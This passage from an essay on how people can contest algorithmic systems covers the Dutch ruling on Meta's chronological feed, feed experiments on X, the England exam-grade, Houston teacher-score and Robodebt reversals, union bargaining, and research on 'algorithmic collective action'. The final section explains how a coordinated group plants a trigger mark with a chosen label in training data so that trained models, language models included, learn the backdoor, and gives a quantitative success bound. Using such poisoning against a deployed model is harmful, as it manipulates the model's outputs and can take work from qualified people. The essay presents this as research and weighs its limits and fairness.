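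The changes came too late for the election. Meta said it needed at least six to twelve months to make them, and on 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes after about three months, on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest that in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million, because Meta would have reached the old cap in 50 days. On a smaller point, it rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that a small downward arrow beside "For You" was too obscure a sign for the other feed, because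 it thought most people would recognise a menu. It didn't consider the missing features, because the group hadn't attached a claim to them.

Bits of Freedom announced in May that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) quotes the company as confident that it complies with the act. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, so for now a user in Belgium has the same legal right but a worse control for switching feeds. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, which is mainly responsible for enforcing the act against the largest platforms, has not officially interpreted what Article 27(3) requires of a design.

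### What changes when the algorithm is off

A persistent switch lets the man control how the app selects posts, but it may not undo the effects of the earlier selection. In a 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

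People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged (by 0.14 standard deviations) and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events (by 0.12). Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party didn't change. Political attitudes also didn't change among people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. In the group that switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so a user who switches the algorithm off still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow.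 If the man changes to a chronological feed, he should also unfollow the tipsters.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used records of whom people had retweeted to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement fell on average and spread more evenly over the accounts people already followed. The simulation assumed that people would see only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so it couldn't show them discovering new accounts, which is one thing an algorithm is good for.

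For the same reason, less personalisation doesn't always mean more autonomy. For *Autonomy and Algorithms* (2025), Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues interviewed 11 editors and technologists at Finnish news organisations, who said personalisation both helps and hinders readers. It can help a reader find what matters to her among hundreds of articles, but it can also narrow what she knows about. Which effect a person regards as a loss of autonomy depends partly on whether he thinks autonomy means having options, acting on his own values or responding to good reasons.

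Fabbri ends by asking whether people would use better controls if they had them. The experiment on X gives a rough answer. X let users choose between the two feeds with tabs, and 24% of participants said they already used the chronological one, although the algorithmic feed was the default. Participants were active users who had joined a survey panel, so the share among all users may differ. Still, the result suggests that a sizeable minority would use a visible switch and that most people would not.

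### A feed from someone else

People gain the most control over a feed when they have a provider other than the platform select what they see. On Bluesky, anyone can create a feed and anyone else can subscribe to it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of these feeds are available, some with tens of thousands of users. *Paper Skygest* describes one that recommends academic papers.

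The man could subscribe to a feed whose author removes gambling content, and leave if too much gets through. He would still be delegating, but to somebody he picked and can dismiss. He may know less about that person than about a large company, and a volunteer can abandon the feed or start promoting a friend's business. The bigger obstacle is that he can do this only where the network allows it. Articles 27 and 38 don't give him a right to bring his own feed to Instagram.

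### What people ask for after seeing their data

Most of these controls come from designers, campaigners and courts. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* instead asked users what they wanted, after making sure they were informed. Over three months in 2020, 47 master's students each chose one of eight platforms, including Facebook, Netflix, Spotify, Tinder and TikTok, and requested their personal data from it under the GDPR. They also explored the platform's own transparency tools, listed everything it had inferred about them, and answered 15 questions in a diary. At the end, each drew one portrait of themselves as they saw themselves and another based on the platform's inferences.

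The students found that having their data didn't mean they could understand it. Platforms often sent raw files in a format meant for software, or explanations in legal language, and students with less technical skill had to ask the researchers for help. The students could see some of what a platform had inferred about them but couldn't dispute it. Many felt they had no control over their data or over what the algorithm did with it.

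The researchers sorted the students' 159 requests into abilities to see, to understand and to act. The most common request for understanding, made by 68% of the students, was to know how the platform reaches automated decisions. The most common request for action was to delete data, followed closely by adding or correcting it. Students also wanted to state their own interests instead of having the platform infer them, to change inferences that were wrong or too sensitive, and to reverse decisions.

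From these requests the study derives "agency affordances". An affordance is something an object makes possible for a particular person, as a handle makes a door easy to open for someone who can reach it. Agency affordances are functions built into a system, and made visible on the screen, that allow and encourage people to direct it. The study describes several qualities they need:

- Discoverability: a person can find the control, for example in a tab on the home screen.
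- Accessibility: people with different skills can use it, so a data download comes as a spreadsheet as well as a raw file.
- Friction: the system sometimes interrupts a habit and gives the person a moment to think.
- Actionability: using the control changes something.

The old Instagram switch fell short on the first and last of these, because it was hard to find and its effect disappeared when the app closed. The Dutch order dealt with both problems. Friction is harder to get right. A pause before a tenth betting video would help the man, but the repeated choices that the court condemned were friction too. Designers have to slow down the habit without making people give up on a decision they have already made.

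The researchers didn't build or test any of these functions. The students were taking a course on data and privacy, and the researchers asked them directly for requests in the diary, so 159 requests from 47 people don't show how much the general public minds. But 77% had never asked a company for their data before, so most weren't experienced activists.

A request for one person's data can't show how a system treats a group. *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI* (Wang and Pea, 2024) discusses collective requests, in which a trade union or a charity helps many people request their data. If 300 drivers pool the data they receive, they can compare their pay for the same journey.

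### Three systems that people stopped

In the best-known cases where people got a faulty public system changed, they used protest, litigation and a public inquiry. Evidence about a whole group was important in these cases.

**England's exam grades.** In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers in England submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm that relied mainly on the ranking and the school's results in earlier years. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for three years, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get it either, however good she was.

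On 13 August, pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. The share of top grades had risen more at private schools than at state comprehensives, partly because the algorithm gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, which are more common at private schools. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, and lawyers prepared challenges. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days before the A-level results came out.

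The government first tried to keep the algorithm by allowing individual appeals. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher. The share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two fifths, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places. The protest removed an unfair rule, but the replacement wasn't accurate, because teachers' grades were also predictions and some teachers had been more generous than others.

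The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret. In 2014 several teachers and their union sued.

In May 2017 a federal judge allowed one of the teachers' claims to go to trial. Public employees with a right to their jobs are entitled to a fair procedure before they lose them, and these teachers had no way to check whether their scores were correct. The district didn't check the scores either. It also refused to promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because the scores depended on one another and recalculating could change everyone's. The judge rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use.

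The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them, and it paid the union's legal costs. It had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, and it continued to appraise teachers in other ways, such as classroom observation. The teachers won without having to prove that any score was wrong, so workers who can't see inside a system may do better to challenge its secrecy than its results.

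From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the software spread her A$26,000 over the whole year. It assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and treated her benefits as an overpayment. The agency then left people to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

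Successful individual appeals changed nothing for anyone else. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit cases, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government continued the scheme and didn't appeal his decision, although an appeal could have produced a binding ruling. Decisions at that level weren't published, so other people with debts couldn't cite them. Meanwhile, a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt collected hundreds of people's stories.

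The practice ended only after test cases in the Federal Court. Legal aid lawyers in Victoria brought one for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action followed, and the judge who approved its settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the idea as early as 2014. Its findings helped people seek more compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

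| | Exam grades | Teacher scores | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Pupils, parents and schools | Teachers and their union | People with debts, legal aid lawyers, a class action, then an inquiry |
| Evidence that mattered | A visible pattern across schools | Nobody affected could check a score | Yearly income can't show what someone earned in a fortnight |
| Time until the change | 4 days after the results | About 3½ years from lawsuit to settlement | Over 4 years from the first trials of the scheme |
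| What replaced the system | Teachers' grades | Appraisal by other means | Evidence of actual income in each fortnight, and refunds |

The pupils had advantages that the others lacked. They all got their results on the same morning, university places depended on a quick answer, and the government already had teachers' grades to replace the algorithm's. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, and the people who got them often felt ashamed and didn't know how many others had received one. How long a reversal took also depended on whom the system hurt, since hundreds of thousands of families with children about to start university are hard for any government to ignore.

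All three campaigns succeeded, so they can't show how often protests or lawsuits fail. They do suggest that a group should begin by finding others with the same result, working out what the cases have in common, and having a replacement ready.

### Bargaining over the rules

Unions can bargain over a system before or during its use, whereas protests and lawsuits usually come after the damage. In November 2024, more than 1,500 warehouse workers at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths went on strike over pay and a productivity system called the Framework, which compared workers with a standard time for each order. Workers feared discipline if they fell short. Supermarket shelves began to empty. The strike ended after 17 days with a pay rise and, according to the United Workers Union, limits on disciplining people for their speed.

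The workers were bargaining over what the company could do with the standard time for an order, so neither side had to settle whether a particular time was right. Such limits are worth bargaining for because a company can revise a formula every month but needs the union's agreement to change the contract. A union can also demand things that no individual right provides, such as notice of a new system or an expert to examine it.

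Bargaining works only for people whose absence costs the other side money, so it doesn't help benefit claimants, who can't strike. A contract also covers only the workplace it was negotiated for, and a union may give up limits on software in exchange for higher pay if its members care more about pay.

### Changing a model by changing its data

People without a contract or a lawyer may still have some influence, because many systems learn from their users' data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much influence a coordinated minority can have on such systems. They mention drivers for the delivery app DoorDash who organised to turn down low-paying orders, hoping the app would learn to offer higher pay.

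Their main example is a website for freelancers, whose software reads CVs and labels each with a skill. A group of freelancers wants the software to label a CV "web developer" whenever it contains a certain harmless mark, such as an unusual character every few lines. The members put the mark in their own CVs and give those CVs the label "web developer". When the company next trains the software on everyone's data, the software learns to connect the mark with the label. Afterwards, a freelancer can add the mark to her CV and get the label.

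The researchers define success as the share of ordinary CVs that would get the chosen label if someone added the mark. They prove that it is at least

1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ − ε / (1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's CVs that already contain the mark. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly those other CVs favour a different label. The last term allows for a model that doesn't fit its data perfectly, and is zero if it does.

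Suppose the group supplies 1% of the CVs, the mark appears in one in 1,000 of the others, Δ is 1 (the worst case) and the model fits perfectly. Success is then at least 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901, or about 90%. If the group supplies only 0.1%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − 999 × 0.001 = 0.001, though actual success may be higher. A mark ten times rarer would bring the smaller group's minimum back to about 90%. So a group of any size should choose a mark that hardly anyone else uses.

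Hardt and colleagues tested the idea by training language models more than 2,000 times on tens of thousands of real CVs, and the results largely matched the theory. Members had less influence when they could change their CVs but not the labels, which is the more realistic case if clients or the company assign the labels.

Later studies found that small groups can have large effects, but they also found more limits. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who add an artist's song at well-chosen places in their playlists. With less than 0.01% of the training data, the fans got the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as other songs that were equally common in the data, and other artists lost little. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, showed that a group's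 success depends heavily on how the company trains its model, which outsiders seldom know. Karan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, found that a group's effectiveness fell by as much as 75% when a second group acted on the same system at the same time.

In all these tests, researchers trained the models themselves, and no company was trying to stop them. A real platform could quickly delete the unusual character from every CV. Anyone can also use the method, including sellers promoting their own products. A freelancer who uses it to get the label "web developer" without having the skill takes work from someone who has it. The method seems easiest to justify when members change only their own data and ask for something they could defend openly, as the fans and the drivers did.

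It also requires people to control the data the system learns from. Houston's teachers couldn't change their pupils' test results, and Australians on benefits couldn't change their tax records.
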